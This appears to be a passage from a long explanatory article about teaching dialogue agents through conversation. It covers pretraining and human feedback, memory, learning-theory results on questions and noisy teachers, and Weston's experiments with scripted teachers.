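# Teaching dialogue agents through conversation with people instead of massive data sets

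## What it means to teach a machine by talking to it

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language. The term covers both the small question-answering programs that researchers built around 2016 and today's general-purpose assistants. Nearly all current agents get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text. An older idea is to teach them roughly as people teach each other. Someone talks with the program, corrects its mistakes and answers its questions, and the program does better the next time.

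Weston (2016) gives a very small example in *Dialog-based Language Learning*. A teacher tells an agent that Mary went to the hallway, John moved to the bathroom and Mary travelled to the kitchen. The teacher then asks where Mary is. The agent answers "bedroom", and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen."

The *teacher* is the person or program that replies to the agent with information it can learn from. In an experiment, a script or another model can fill this role, and it is then called a *simulated teacher* (Weston's was a script). The agent is the *learner*. *Interactive learning* means that the learner acts, the teacher responds, and the response changes what the learner does later. If the learner also chooses what to ask, that is *active learning*. *Teacher error* is any feedback that would teach the learner something false or unwanted, whether it comes from a mistake, ignorance,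 politeness or malice.

The hardest part is making sure that teaching "changes what the learner does later". An assistant may readily accept the correction that Mary is in the kitchen, then make the same kind of mistake with another user an hour later. Whether it repeats the mistake depends on how its developers trained it and where the correction is stored.

### How developers make today's agents

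A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training adjusts the weights, and they keep their values from one conversation to the next.

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI pretrained the model of that name on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and tried to keep machine-written text out. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 170,000 years to finish it. That amount of text is also many thousands of times what a child hears while growing up. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical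 Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion are distinct, because the training run went over code and scientific text more than twice on average.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but no particular way of responding to people. Developers then usually *fine-tune* it, which means training its weights further on a smaller set of feedback or chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

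Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses people's ratings of answers. Microsoft AI has annotators look at several answers to the same prompt side by side and score each from 1 to 5. It fine-tunes a version of its own model to predict those scores. The agent then generates many answers, and the score predictor assigns each one a *reward*, a number that measures how good the agent's action was (here, the estimated chance of a 5). Training adjusts the agent's weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

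Human scores are now only one source of reward. Microsoft AI also uses other models as judges, and automatic checks for instructions that allow them, such as a ten-word limit. Reflection AI's agent made over 100 million attempts at tasks like coding, mathematics and web search in four weeks of reinforcement learning, too many for any staff of annotators to grade.

So people already teach these agents, in a sense, but not through conversation. An annotator who rates an answer 2 out of 5 does not explain what was wrong with it, and the agent has no way to ask. This teaching also ends at release, when developers freeze the weights. The news site Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn* that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

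### What a teacher can say back

When the agent wrongly answers "bedroom", the least informative reply is a bare "No, that's incorrect." If a thousand answers were possible, that reply rules out one of them, whereas "No, the answer is kitchen" rules out all but one. Turing (1950) illustrated the point with a pupil who could discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The pupil would end up very sore, because the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing concluded that the teacher needs some other, "unemotional" channel, in practice a language. Weston adds that, in practice, an unskilled learner gets almost everything wrong, so if it is told only whether it is right, it hardly ever receives a yes.

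Hints and reasons fall somewhere between the verdict and the answer. Weston's hints name only the category of the right answer ("No, they are downstairs"). The reasons cite a fact, so an agent that says John is in the hallway is told "No, because John moved to the bathroom." A reason could help correct more than one answer, since an agent that loses track of John probably loses track of Mary too. But such feedback also requires more of the learner, since "downstairs" helps only if the learner already connects kitchens with downstairs.

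An untrained model has to learn what even "no" means, which is why Weston added a separate reward, comparable to a nod of the head, to most of the set-ups. A pretrained model has already seen "no" in millions of contexts and doesn't need that reward. The same correction can therefore be nearly useless to one model and sufficient for another, so it matters a good deal which kind an experiment used.

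A teacher can also demonstrate. In Weston's version, the learner sees an expert student answer correctly and imitates it, much as a child might imitate two parents it overhears talking. Because the learner takes no part in the conversation, demonstration alone is close to ordinary training on examples, and Weston treats it as the baseline for everything else. Finally, the learner can take the initiative by asking "Can you help me?" after a wrong answer, and it then gets the answer or a relevant fact.

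Real users are less orderly and may complain, rephrase their request, correct the agent, thank it or leave. Researchers call these reactions *natural feedback* when nobody asked the user for a rating.

### Where a lesson can be kept

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her company's financial year starts in July, not January. At first the correction exists only in the conversation. The model generates each reply from the text that precedes it, so it can use the July date at once. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model uses information from earlier in the conversation without any change to its weights. The correction is lost when the conversation ends.

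Making room for a longer conversation only postpones the loss. Reflection AI's model can hold a million tokens. But according to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), large contexts cause delays and weaken coherence, and summaries, a common remedy, permanently lose details.

The software around the model can instead write the July date to an external memory, such as a file or database, and paste it into later conversations. Most deployed agents use stores of this kind, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). They are practical because someone can open the memory, find the wrong date and fix it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such a memory as explicit, inspectable and updatable. However, the memory uses extra computation on every turn, and the lesson helps only when the search brings up the right note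 at the right moment. The model's weights do not change. Transformer compares the agent to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note is about as good as knowledge for remembering a date, but probably a good deal worse for a skill such as working out deadlines correctly.

Once a lesson is trained into the weights, the model no longer has to look it up, and training can change skills as well as facts. But *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* notes that a fact such as a user's birthday is hard to find in the weights and hard to remove, and that each new fact requires more fine-tuning. New training can also overwrite the model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit the damage by training a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, though Transformer reports that this handles small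 updates better than large changes of skill. And if every chat updated the weights that all users share, malicious users could easily train the model to be racist.

*Route to Remember* (2026) tested storing a user's history in a model's weights. The model recalled recent facts well but older ones less reliably, and it could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The paper addressed this by having the model answer from its weights and then checking the answer against a text store, so a system may be able to use both kinds of storage.

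### Three claims that people run together

People who say machines should learn by conversation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest claim is that teaching can replace pretraining. A fair test starts with untrained weights, supplies a teacher and counts the lessons. It measures *sample efficiency*, which is how much the learner gains per example, question or correction. Children are relevant because they learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a model gets. Experiments on pretrained models can't test this claim, however few corrections the model needs, because it can interpret those corrections only after training on trillions of tokens.

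A more modest claim is that teaching can replace the large labelled sets that developers use after pretraining. A pretrained model is the right starting point for testing this claim. Researchers would need to show that, for example, a hundred corrections in plain language improve the model as much as ten thousand scores. They should compare hours of human effort rather than numbers of items, since an explanation takes longer to write than a score from 1 to 5.

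Another claim is that teaching can keep an agent learning after it is deployed. Here retention matters more than sample efficiency. The agent has to remember a lesson after the conversation ends without forgetting earlier ones, and the lessons come from users who never agreed to be teachers and are sometimes wrong. Success in a laboratory with careful teachers leaves most of these problems open. So does an assistant accepting a correction in a chat, because that demonstrates only in-context learning, which doesn't last beyond the conversation.

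Someone can think that replacing pretraining is hopeless and still expect deployed agents to learn from their users.

### Where the idea came from

Turing proposed something like the boldest version, in order to save labour. He reckoned that writing a program able to pass for a human in conversation would take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and educating it, which he guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child. The proposal already contains the problem of teacher error. In one illustration, the machine does its homework when told to because it has stored "Everything that teacher says is true" as an established fact, but such a machine would also believe a teacher's mistakes. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, which is still true of anyone trying to tell whether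 a correction has worked.

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) developed the idea in more detail in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. They wanted a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a human with similar prior knowledge. A machine that has mastered addition, for instance, should have little trouble learning subtraction. They proposed a simulated kindergarten, where a scripted teacher sets tasks in a small text world and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The learner first copies commands, then connects them with their effects, then carries out orders such as finding an apple. Searching for the apple at random can take very long, so the teacher also trains the learner to ask for directions and follow them.

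The script needs only a short list of acceptable answers, because the kindergarten is meant to produce a fast learner, and human users provide the real education afterwards. Mikolov and colleagues planned for the learner to eventually read and look up information on the internet, but only after it had been taught. Today's developers train their models on text first and teach them afterwards.

A few months later Weston, from the same company's research group, set out the aim of building an agent that learns while it converses, and began testing the idea with scripted teachers. The rest of this literature has mostly pursued the same aim. A Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), extended the work to human teachers.

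### The rival positions

Some people think agents don't need teachers and would simply carry on scaling. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer quotes, expects larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". The obvious objection is that the supply of human text is limited. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, which developers will have used up between 2026 and 2032. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens are already a tenth of that. Many laboratories are adding model-written text, and the published evidence suggests that this does no harm as long as it supplements human text rather than replacing it.

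Mikolov and colleagues, like others who favour human teachers, argue that conversation lets a learner ask for what it lacks. The weak points of this approach are the teacher's time and knowledge.

The third camp objects to relying on human knowledge. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. If a human expert decides in advance which action is good, the agent can never discover a better strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Their example is AlphaProof, a system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, describes the company's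 goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

Recent practice partly supports them. Reflection AI found that its model kept improving as the company put more computation into reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. But the model was first trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, so the experience added to human data rather than replacing it.

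Silver and Sutton's position is also more compatible with conversation than their slogan suggests. They remark that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience. They object to a person judging a cake recipe before anyone has baked it. But they think an agent should learn from a user's report that the cake tasted bad, because that report describes a consequence of the recipe.

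## What theory says a teacher can save

Suppose an assistant has to learn a company's rule that expense claims above a certain amount need a manager's signature. The limit is between $0 and $1,000, and the assistant has to find it to within a dollar, or 0.001 of the range. Learning theorists use this problem, finding a cut-off point on a line, as a standard illustration because the number of examples needed depends so heavily on who picks them.

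In ordinary training, nobody picks the examples. The assistant reads past claims for random amounts, each labelled with whether it needed a signature, and guesses that the limit is the smallest amount that needed one. The guess is more than a dollar too high only if no claim fell within the dollar just above the true limit. If all amounts are equally likely, a claim falls within that dollar with probability ε = 0.001, and m claims all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep the chance of failure down to δ, the assistant needs about ln(1/δ)/ε claims. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the assistant needs about 3,000 claims.

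Nearly all of those labels are redundant. Once the assistant has narrowed the limit to between $400 and $430, the label on a $75 claim adds no information.

An assistant that can ask questions needs far fewer examples. It asks about $500, hears that such a claim needs a signature, asks about $250, and keeps halving the range. Ten questions are enough to find the limit to the nearest dollar, since 2^10 is 1,024. In general, it needs log₂(1/ε) questions. If the company wanted the limit to the nearest ten cents, the assistant would need 14 questions, while the random method would need 30,000 claims.

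A teacher who already knows the limit can teach it with two examples, a $412 claim that needs no signature and a $413 claim that does. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the three methods. The learner's error is about 1/n after n random examples and about 1/2^n after n questions the learner chooses, while a taught learner needs only two examples.

The same two examples also fit other rules, however, such as one requiring a signature for odd amounts. They are enough only for a learner that has already ruled out such rules, and the ten questions rely on the same assumption. A pretrained model has been trained on plenty of expense policies and probably favors a single limit. A model with untrained weights has no such preference, so these small numbers don't apply to it.

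### Counting questions and counting lessons

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) formalized learning by asking questions, now known as query learning. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, one of which is true, and questions a teacher who answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single case, as the assistant did with $500. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample. For example, a learner of poker might propose that any hand with two or three cards of equal value wins, and the teacher could show it a pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks.

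Angluin doubted that human experts could reliably confirm a whole rule, and suggested testing the rule on random cases instead. Asking about single cases can also be hard. A program learning to recognise tumours would have to draw a convincing X-ray before it could ask about one. This is easier for a dialogue agent, which can write out the case it wants to ask about.

The number of answers a learner needs is its *label complexity*, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of calls to whatever supplies the labels. Unlabelled examples are not counted. For the expense limit, label complexity is about 3,000 with random examples and 10 with chosen questions.

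*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how many labelled examples a teacher needs. Each rule in a class C has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits it and no other rule in C. The *teaching dimension*, td(C), is the length of that list for the hardest rule. For expense limits, it is 2. A learner who asks about single cases needs at least td(C) questions to identify the hardest rule, because those cases and their answers would themselves make up a list that fits only that rule.

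Goldman and Kearns also had to rule out cheating. A teacher and learner could agree that the amount of one claim encodes the limit, and a single example would then be enough to teach any limit. To prevent this, Goldman and Kearns require the list to work on every learner whose rule fits the examples it has seen.

Under that requirement, some very simple rules are hard to teach. Suppose a claim can be for any of 1,000 amounts, and either every claim needs a signature or exactly one amount is exempt. To teach that every claim needs a signature, the teacher has to show all 1,000 amounts, since any amount left out might be the exempt one. If the learner already knows that one amount is exempt, a single example showing that amount is enough. To teach the rule without exemptions, a person would just say "there are no exceptions", which can replace all 1,000 examples if the learner understands it.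 The teaching dimension doesn't measure this saving because it counts only examples.

### Where good questions stop helping

A small change to the rule can eliminate the saving from chosen questions. Suppose the company audits only the claims in one band, a dollar wide, and the assistant has to find it. If it asks about $500 and the answer is no, it has ruled out one band in a thousand and has no hint about where to look next. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), pictures the possible rules as a star, with "the company audits nothing" at the centre and each possible band at the end of a spoke. Every question cuts off one spoke, so even for a 50% chance of finding the band, the assistant has to try about half of them. The label complexity is again on the order of 1/ε, as with random examples.

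Wide bands are much easier. If the company audits everything from $300 to $400, the assistant should need about ten random questions to find an amount in the band, and it can then find each end by halving. So the number of questions depends on which rule is true, and the learner can't know that in advance.

Dasgupta measures the difficulty with a *splitting index*, ρ. The learner still has to tell some pairs of rules apart, and ρ is roughly the fraction of those pairs that a good question is sure to split. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ answers. For the signature limit, ρ is 1/2 at any level of precision, but for narrow bands it shrinks to about ε.

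Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, found similar trouble with rules that give each of d features a weight and answer yes when the weighted total passes a threshold. A learner that picks its questions from a pool of existing examples gains essentially nothing over having random examples labelled, unless the pool is exponentially large in d. A learner that can make up its own examples does gain, but it still needs about 1/p questions to find a first case of the rarer answer, where p is the share of cases with that answer. Most of those questions become unnecessary if someone gives the learner a few rare cases at the start.

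A teacher is well suited to doing that. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) points out that a single example from inside the hidden band cuts the number of further questions from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Its practical example is a hate-speech filter. A random batch of text will probably contain no hate speech, but a person with a search engine can find some immediately. The same person can also watch what the filter lets through and report a clear miss. In cases like these, the teacher saves the most questions by volunteering an example that the learner could not have asked for.

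Richer questions can also reduce the number of answers a learner needs. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies rules that divide a plane with a straight line, where asking only for yes-or-no labels saves nothing in the worst case. If the learner can also ask which of two examples lies closer to the line, much as one might ask somebody which of two films they preferred, it can label all n examples with about log n questions. With three or more features, the method needs extra conditions, such as a clear gap between the two classes. A learner allowed to ask anything could in theory halve the possibilities with every question, but Kane and colleagues warn against this because earlier experiments had shown that overly rich questions may work badly with human annotators.

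Language probably contains both kinds of problem. Basic word order resembles the expense limit, because a few answers settle how to build thousands of sentences. Irregular verbs are more like narrow bands, since learning that "go" becomes "went" doesn't help with "buy". Word meanings look even harder to learn through questions. A learner that could ask only whether "accordion" means a particular object would hear "no" almost every time, but a teacher can avoid all those questions by pointing at an accordion. This is an analogy, because none of these theorems is about natural language and a real learner can guess a good deal from related words. Still, it suggests that well-chosen questions will save less in language as a whole than they do on a single cut-off. Gains on ordinary classification tasks also fall well short of the cut-off example. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in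 *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found a gain of only 1–4% over random sampling.

### When the teacher is sometimes wrong

So far the manager has answered every question correctly. Suppose instead that each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even one mistake can do lasting harm, because if the manager wrongly says that a $500 claim needs no signature, the assistant never searches below $500 again.

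The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality about averages, gives a sufficient number of repeats. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the majority of k answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2k(1/2 − p)²), which is e^(−0.18k) for p = 0.2. To get all ten questions right with 95% confidence, the assistant can allow each one a 0.005 chance of failure, because ten such chances add up to at most 0.05. That takes ln(200)/0.18, or about 30, repeats of each question, for 300 questions in all. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 15 repeats are enough, but that still makes the lesson 15 times as long.

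Majority voting is also wasteful, because it repeats the question about each amount equally often, even when the first few answers have settled it. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses a better method. The learner keeps a weight for every possible limit and asks about an amount that splits the total weight roughly in half. It then shifts weight towards the limits that agree with the answer. No single answer rules out a limit, so the search can recover from a mistake.

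If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability p, finding the right one of n possible limits takes log₂(n)/(1 − H(p)) questions plus some smaller terms. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how much uncertainty the errors leave in each answer. A perfect answer to an evenly balanced question gives one bit of information, but an answer with a 20% chance of error gives only 0.28 of a bit. At that error rate, the main term for 1,000 possible limits is about 36 questions, and the smaller terms add noticeably to that. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no reliable method can use far fewer questions than the main term.

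All of this depends on the errors being independent. A manager who misremembers the limit as $450 will say that a $430 claim needs no signature however often the assistant asks. After 300 questions, the assistant will be very confident that the limit is $450. Another manager might expose the mistake, as might a claim that the accounts department sends back. Assuming independence is probably optimistic even for honest slips, because people tend to hesitate over borderline cases, and a learner searching for a limit asks mostly about those.

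Sometimes no rule fits all the answers. The company's managers may apply the policy inconsistently, so that even the best single limit gets some past claims wrong. Theorists had wondered for two decades whether choosing the questions always helps here. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that it does, for every class of rules. Choosing the questions multiplies the main term in the number of labels needed by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. If the best limit misjudges 5% of claims, the learner needs about a twentieth as many labels, up to a constant factor. This saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the drop from 3,000 labels to 10.

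### What a sentence adds

A manager would normally say "no, you're still a long way under the limit", or just state the limit, rather than answer 300 yes-or-no questions. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how much such remarks can save.

In this set-up, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a remark about it in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees, so it must work out from the remarks alone which actions are good. It considers *hypotheses*, or descriptions of how things might be, such as "the limit is $412". It also has a *verifier*, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that gives a penalty of 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with remark o about action a, and a positive penalty otherwise. Suppose the agent sends a $200 claim for signature and is told that it is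 well under the limit. The hypothesis "the limit is $210" incurs a penalty, but "the limit is $412" does not. A hypothesis that has incurred no penalty so far may still be false.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem with a quantity they call the *transfer eluder dimension*. Take two hypotheses, η and η′, and suppose that η′ is true. Let D(a) be the average penalty that η incurs on remarks about action a, minus the smallest average penalty that any hypothesis could incur on them. If D(a) is small, remarks about a can hardly tell the two hypotheses apart. Now suppose the agent has tried actions a₁ to aₙ and is considering a new action, a. The new action is *dependent* on the earlier ones, at precision ε, if for every pair of hypotheses

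D(a₁) + … + D(aₙ) ≤ ε² implies |r(η, a) − r(η′, a)| ≤ ε,

where r(η, a) is the reward of a under η. Put in words, any two hypotheses that the earlier remarks failed to separate also roughly agree about how good a is, so the agent has little left to find out about it. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one is independent of those before it. It is roughly the number of times the agent can still be in the dark about an action after hearing everything said about the previous ones. Remarks made of random words give it an infinite value.

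Their main example is a problem with a hidden solution of L steps and K options for the agent at each step. The dimension depends on what the teacher says after each attempt. The last column gives the figures for five steps with ten options each, leaving out constant factors.

| What the teacher says | Dimension grows as | K = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | K^L | 100,000 |
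| Which step is the first wrong one | K × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

An agent that hears only whether the whole solution is right has to search through complete sequences, much like Turing's pupil trying to guess "Casabianca". If the teacher points out the first mistake, the agent can work on one step at a time, and if the teacher also corrects it, the number of options at each step no longer matters. Learning from language feedback can therefore be exponentially faster than learning from reward. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than reward, provided it distinguishes hypotheses at least as well.

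They then give an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis the remarks haven't contradicted. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. Over T attempts, its total shortfall from the best possible reward grows at most roughly as T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. In a practical version, a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, this version generally did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model simply reasoning and then acting.

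The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true hypothesis has to be among those the agent considers, and the agent must know which actions would be good if a given hypothesis were true. It must also be able to tell when a remark contradicts a hypothesis, so it must already understand the teacher's language. The theory therefore supports teaching a pretrained model in words, but gives no reason to think that words could replace pretraining. It also covers only learning within a context, so it guarantees the exponential saving there but not that the agent will remember the lesson in the next conversation.

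Finally, the feedback has to be *unbiased*, meaning that on average the true hypothesis must fit the remarks at least as well as any other. The proofs still hold with noise and small departures from this condition. They don't cover a manager who sincerely believes the limit is $450 and can pass that mistake on in a single sentence.

### A whole language in yes-or-no answers

Counting bits also gives a rough idea of what it would take to teach an entire language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a best guess of 12.5 million bits for what an adult English speaker has learned about the language. About 12 million of these are for word meanings, assuming that a speaker knows 40,000 words and that each meaning takes 300 bits to specify. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits.

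A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. At one answer every ten seconds, 12.5 million answers would take about four years without stopping. The estimate of 12.5 million bits is very rough. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound of about 0.8 million bits would take three months, and their upper bound of about 40 million bits would take 13 years.

Four years is the best case for the central estimate, because it assumes that the teacher is never wrong and that every question halves the remaining possibilities. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, the lessons would take about 14 years. If the learner were mostly guessing, so that only one answer in a thousand was "yes", each answer would carry about 0.011 of a bit, and the lessons would take about 350 years. Teaching a language from nothing using only yes-or-no answers is therefore impractical.

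The calculation does not rule out teaching in sentences, because a sentence like "The limit is $412" gives a learner about as much information as ten perfect answers. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that a learner that already has 40,000 concepts, and needs only to match words to them, gains about 15 bits when a teacher pairs one word with its meaning. Forty thousand such lessons, at ten seconds each, would take less than five days. A learner that must also acquire the concepts needs closer to 300 bits per word, and it can get many bits from an explanation only if it already understands most of the words in it.

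The 1.5-megabyte figure also leaves out much that a dialogue agent needs. Mollica and Piantadosi did not count knowledge of which words tend to follow which, of how people use language in context to mean more than they literally say, or of facts about the world, such as what an expense claim is.

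## Experiments with scripted teachers and untrained models

An untrained learner can't understand an explanation, but it might still learn from a teacher's replies if it sees enough of them. Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups tested this by using scripts to teach small neural networks that started from random weights. Hardly anyone would build a dialogue agent this way now, but these are among the few experiments that bear directly on whether teaching could replace pretraining. One of their methods has also recently come back into use.

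### Copying answers

Weston used two sets of questions. One had 1,000 training questions about toy stories like the one in which Mary goes to the kitchen. The other had about 96,000 questions about films, which the network could answer by searching a store of about 85,000 facts. For each set, Weston wrote ten versions of the teacher's script, from plain verdicts to full corrections.

Weston produced the student's side of these conversations in advance, using a program that had access to the right answers and gave them 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. The network then trained on the finished transcripts. All the training methods could therefore use identical data, but the network's own mistakes never affected what the teacher said.

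The network turns the question and each sentence of the story into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It compares the question with every sentence, gives the most similar sentences the most weight, and adds the weighted sum of the sentence vectors to the question's vector. It does this twice. The result, u, combines the question with the relevant parts of the story. The network then scores each answer on a fixed list against u and picks the best match, so it doesn't need to compose a sentence.

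The simplest way to train the network is *imitation*, which makes the student's answer in the transcript more probable, whether right or wrong, and ignores the teacher's reply. This works very well when the student is an expert, and the network reached 100% on the toy stories and 80% on films. Imitation works badly when the student is usually wrong. The network scored 28% on the toy stories when the student was right 10% of the time and the teacher said only whether each answer was right.

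*Reward-based imitation* copies only the answers that earned a reward, which raised the score from 28% to 92%. But this method also doesn't use the teacher's words, so it learns nothing from "No, the answer is kitchen." When Weston removed the rewards and left only the words, the method had no rewarded answers to copy and scored about 20–30%.

### Predicting the teacher's reply

Weston's third method, *forward prediction*, trains the network to predict what the teacher will say next. The network receives the story, the question and the student's answer, and has to pick the teacher's reply from a list.

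Suppose the possible answers have vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, and the student in the transcript gave answer a. The network first computes a probability pᵢ for each possible answer from the match between yᵢ and u, exactly as it would if it were answering the question itself. It then computes

o = Σᵢ pᵢ (yᵢ + β·[a = yᵢ]).

The bracket equals 1 for the student's answer and 0 for all others. The vector β is a marker whose values the network also learns. Finally, the network combines o with u and uses the result to score the possible replies. Training adjusts the weights to make the teacher's actual reply more probable.

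Multiplying out the formula makes it easier to see why this works. The marker appears only once in the sum, multiplied by the probability of the student's answer, so

o = Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ + pₐβ.

The amount of marker in o is therefore the probability that the network gives to the student's answer. In a story with five rooms, an untrained network gives each room a probability of about 0.2, so o contains the same amount of marker whether the student answers "kitchen" or "bedroom", and the network can't predict which answer will get a "yes". If it gives the kitchen 0.9 and the bedroom 0.02, the amount of marker differs greatly between the two answers, and the verdict becomes easy to predict. Training to predict verdicts therefore pushes the network towards giving a high probability to Mary's actual location. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict replies and used the probabilities pᵢ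 to answer questions directly.

This also explains how a network can improve without any reward. To predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong", the network has to be able to work out the answer, even though training doesn't treat "right" as better than "wrong". Corrections from the teacher teach the answer more directly, because predicting "No, the answer is kitchen" requires predicting "kitchen".

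Weston also combined forward prediction with reward-based imitation by training one set of weights on both objectives in turn. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all four methods on the toy stories when the student in the transcripts was right 10% of the time.

| Teacher's script | Imitation | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert student to copy, no reply | 100 | 100 | 30 | 99 |
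| "Right" or "wrong" | 28 | 92 | 54 | 92 |
| Right answer after a mistake | 37 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Hint after a mistake | 23 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Relevant fact after a mistake | 24 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Right answer after a mistake, half the rewards missing | 22 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Right answer after a mistake, no rewards | 34 | 22 | 98 | 99 |
| Mixture of expert answers and verdicts | 89 | 98 | 64 | 98 |
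| Student asks for help and gets the answer | 30 | 89 | 15 | 90 |
| Student asks for help and gets a fact | 25 | 96 | 30 | 95 |

With 95% as the passing score, the combined method passed all ten versions when the student was right half the time, and eight when the student was right 10% or 1% of the time. Forward prediction alone failed when the student had to ask for help, apparently because the request separated the teacher's information from the original question. A single extra turn made it fail, which is discouraging for using it in longer conversations.

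It also did badly when the feedback was only "right" or "wrong" and the student was rarely right. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 54% and then 30% as the share of right answers fell from 50% to 10% and then 1%. This is probably because when nearly every reply is "wrong", a network can predict "wrong" every time and almost always be correct.

In most of the transcripts, the student's mistakes were spread evenly over the possible answers, which Weston suspected made learning easier. In a further test, the student was right about half the time and the teacher said only whether each answer was right or wrong. When Weston changed half of the wrong guesses to "bathroom", forward prediction scored 68% instead of 93%. "Bathroom" was wrong more often than not in these transcripts, so a network could predict many of the teacher's responses by checking for that one word. Real learners tend to repeat particular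 mistakes, so 68% is probably the more realistic figure.

On films, the combined method averaged 69%, 60% and 50% over the ten scripts as the student got worse, against 80% for imitating an expert. When the teacher supplied the right answer after every mistake, and so gave away as much as an expert would, the network still reached only 69%, 65% and 62%. Hints were less dependable than supplied answers. With a student who was right 1% of the time, the combined method scored 32% with hints and 34% when the teacher said only whether each answer was right. The network therefore learned less from conversations about 96,000 questions than from ordinary labels for the same questions. On the toy stories it did about as well with either, but conversation didn't reduce the number of examples it needed on the stories or the films.

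### When the learner's own answers become its data

In Weston's earlier work, a program with access to the right answers produced the learner's side of the conversation. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), including Weston himself, objected that a real learner has no such program. They built a simulator in which the network starts with random weights and answers the questions itself. The script replies, the network trains on the replies, and the improved network answers the next questions.

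In one version, the network trained after every small batch of questions. Reward-based imitation could then get stuck, with the network repeating the few answers that had earned rewards without trying others. Li and colleagues fixed this by making it answer at random some of the time. They also found that the batch size made little difference, so a developer can put an agent into use, collect many conversations and retrain it later.

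In a further experiment, the network answered all the toy questions, trained on all the replies until it stopped improving, and then started again. The teacher corrected every mistake and rewarded half of the right answers. Over six rounds, reward-based imitation rose steadily from 74% to 98%. Forward prediction scored 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%.

The network's own success caused the collapses. After the third round it answered everything correctly, so in the next batch of conversations the teacher said little except "Yes, that's right!" The network could predict those replies without knowing where anybody was, so nothing in the training rewarded it for keeping its knowledge of the stories, and it lost most of it. It then made many mistakes, so the teacher corrected it again, and it relearned the answers from those corrections.

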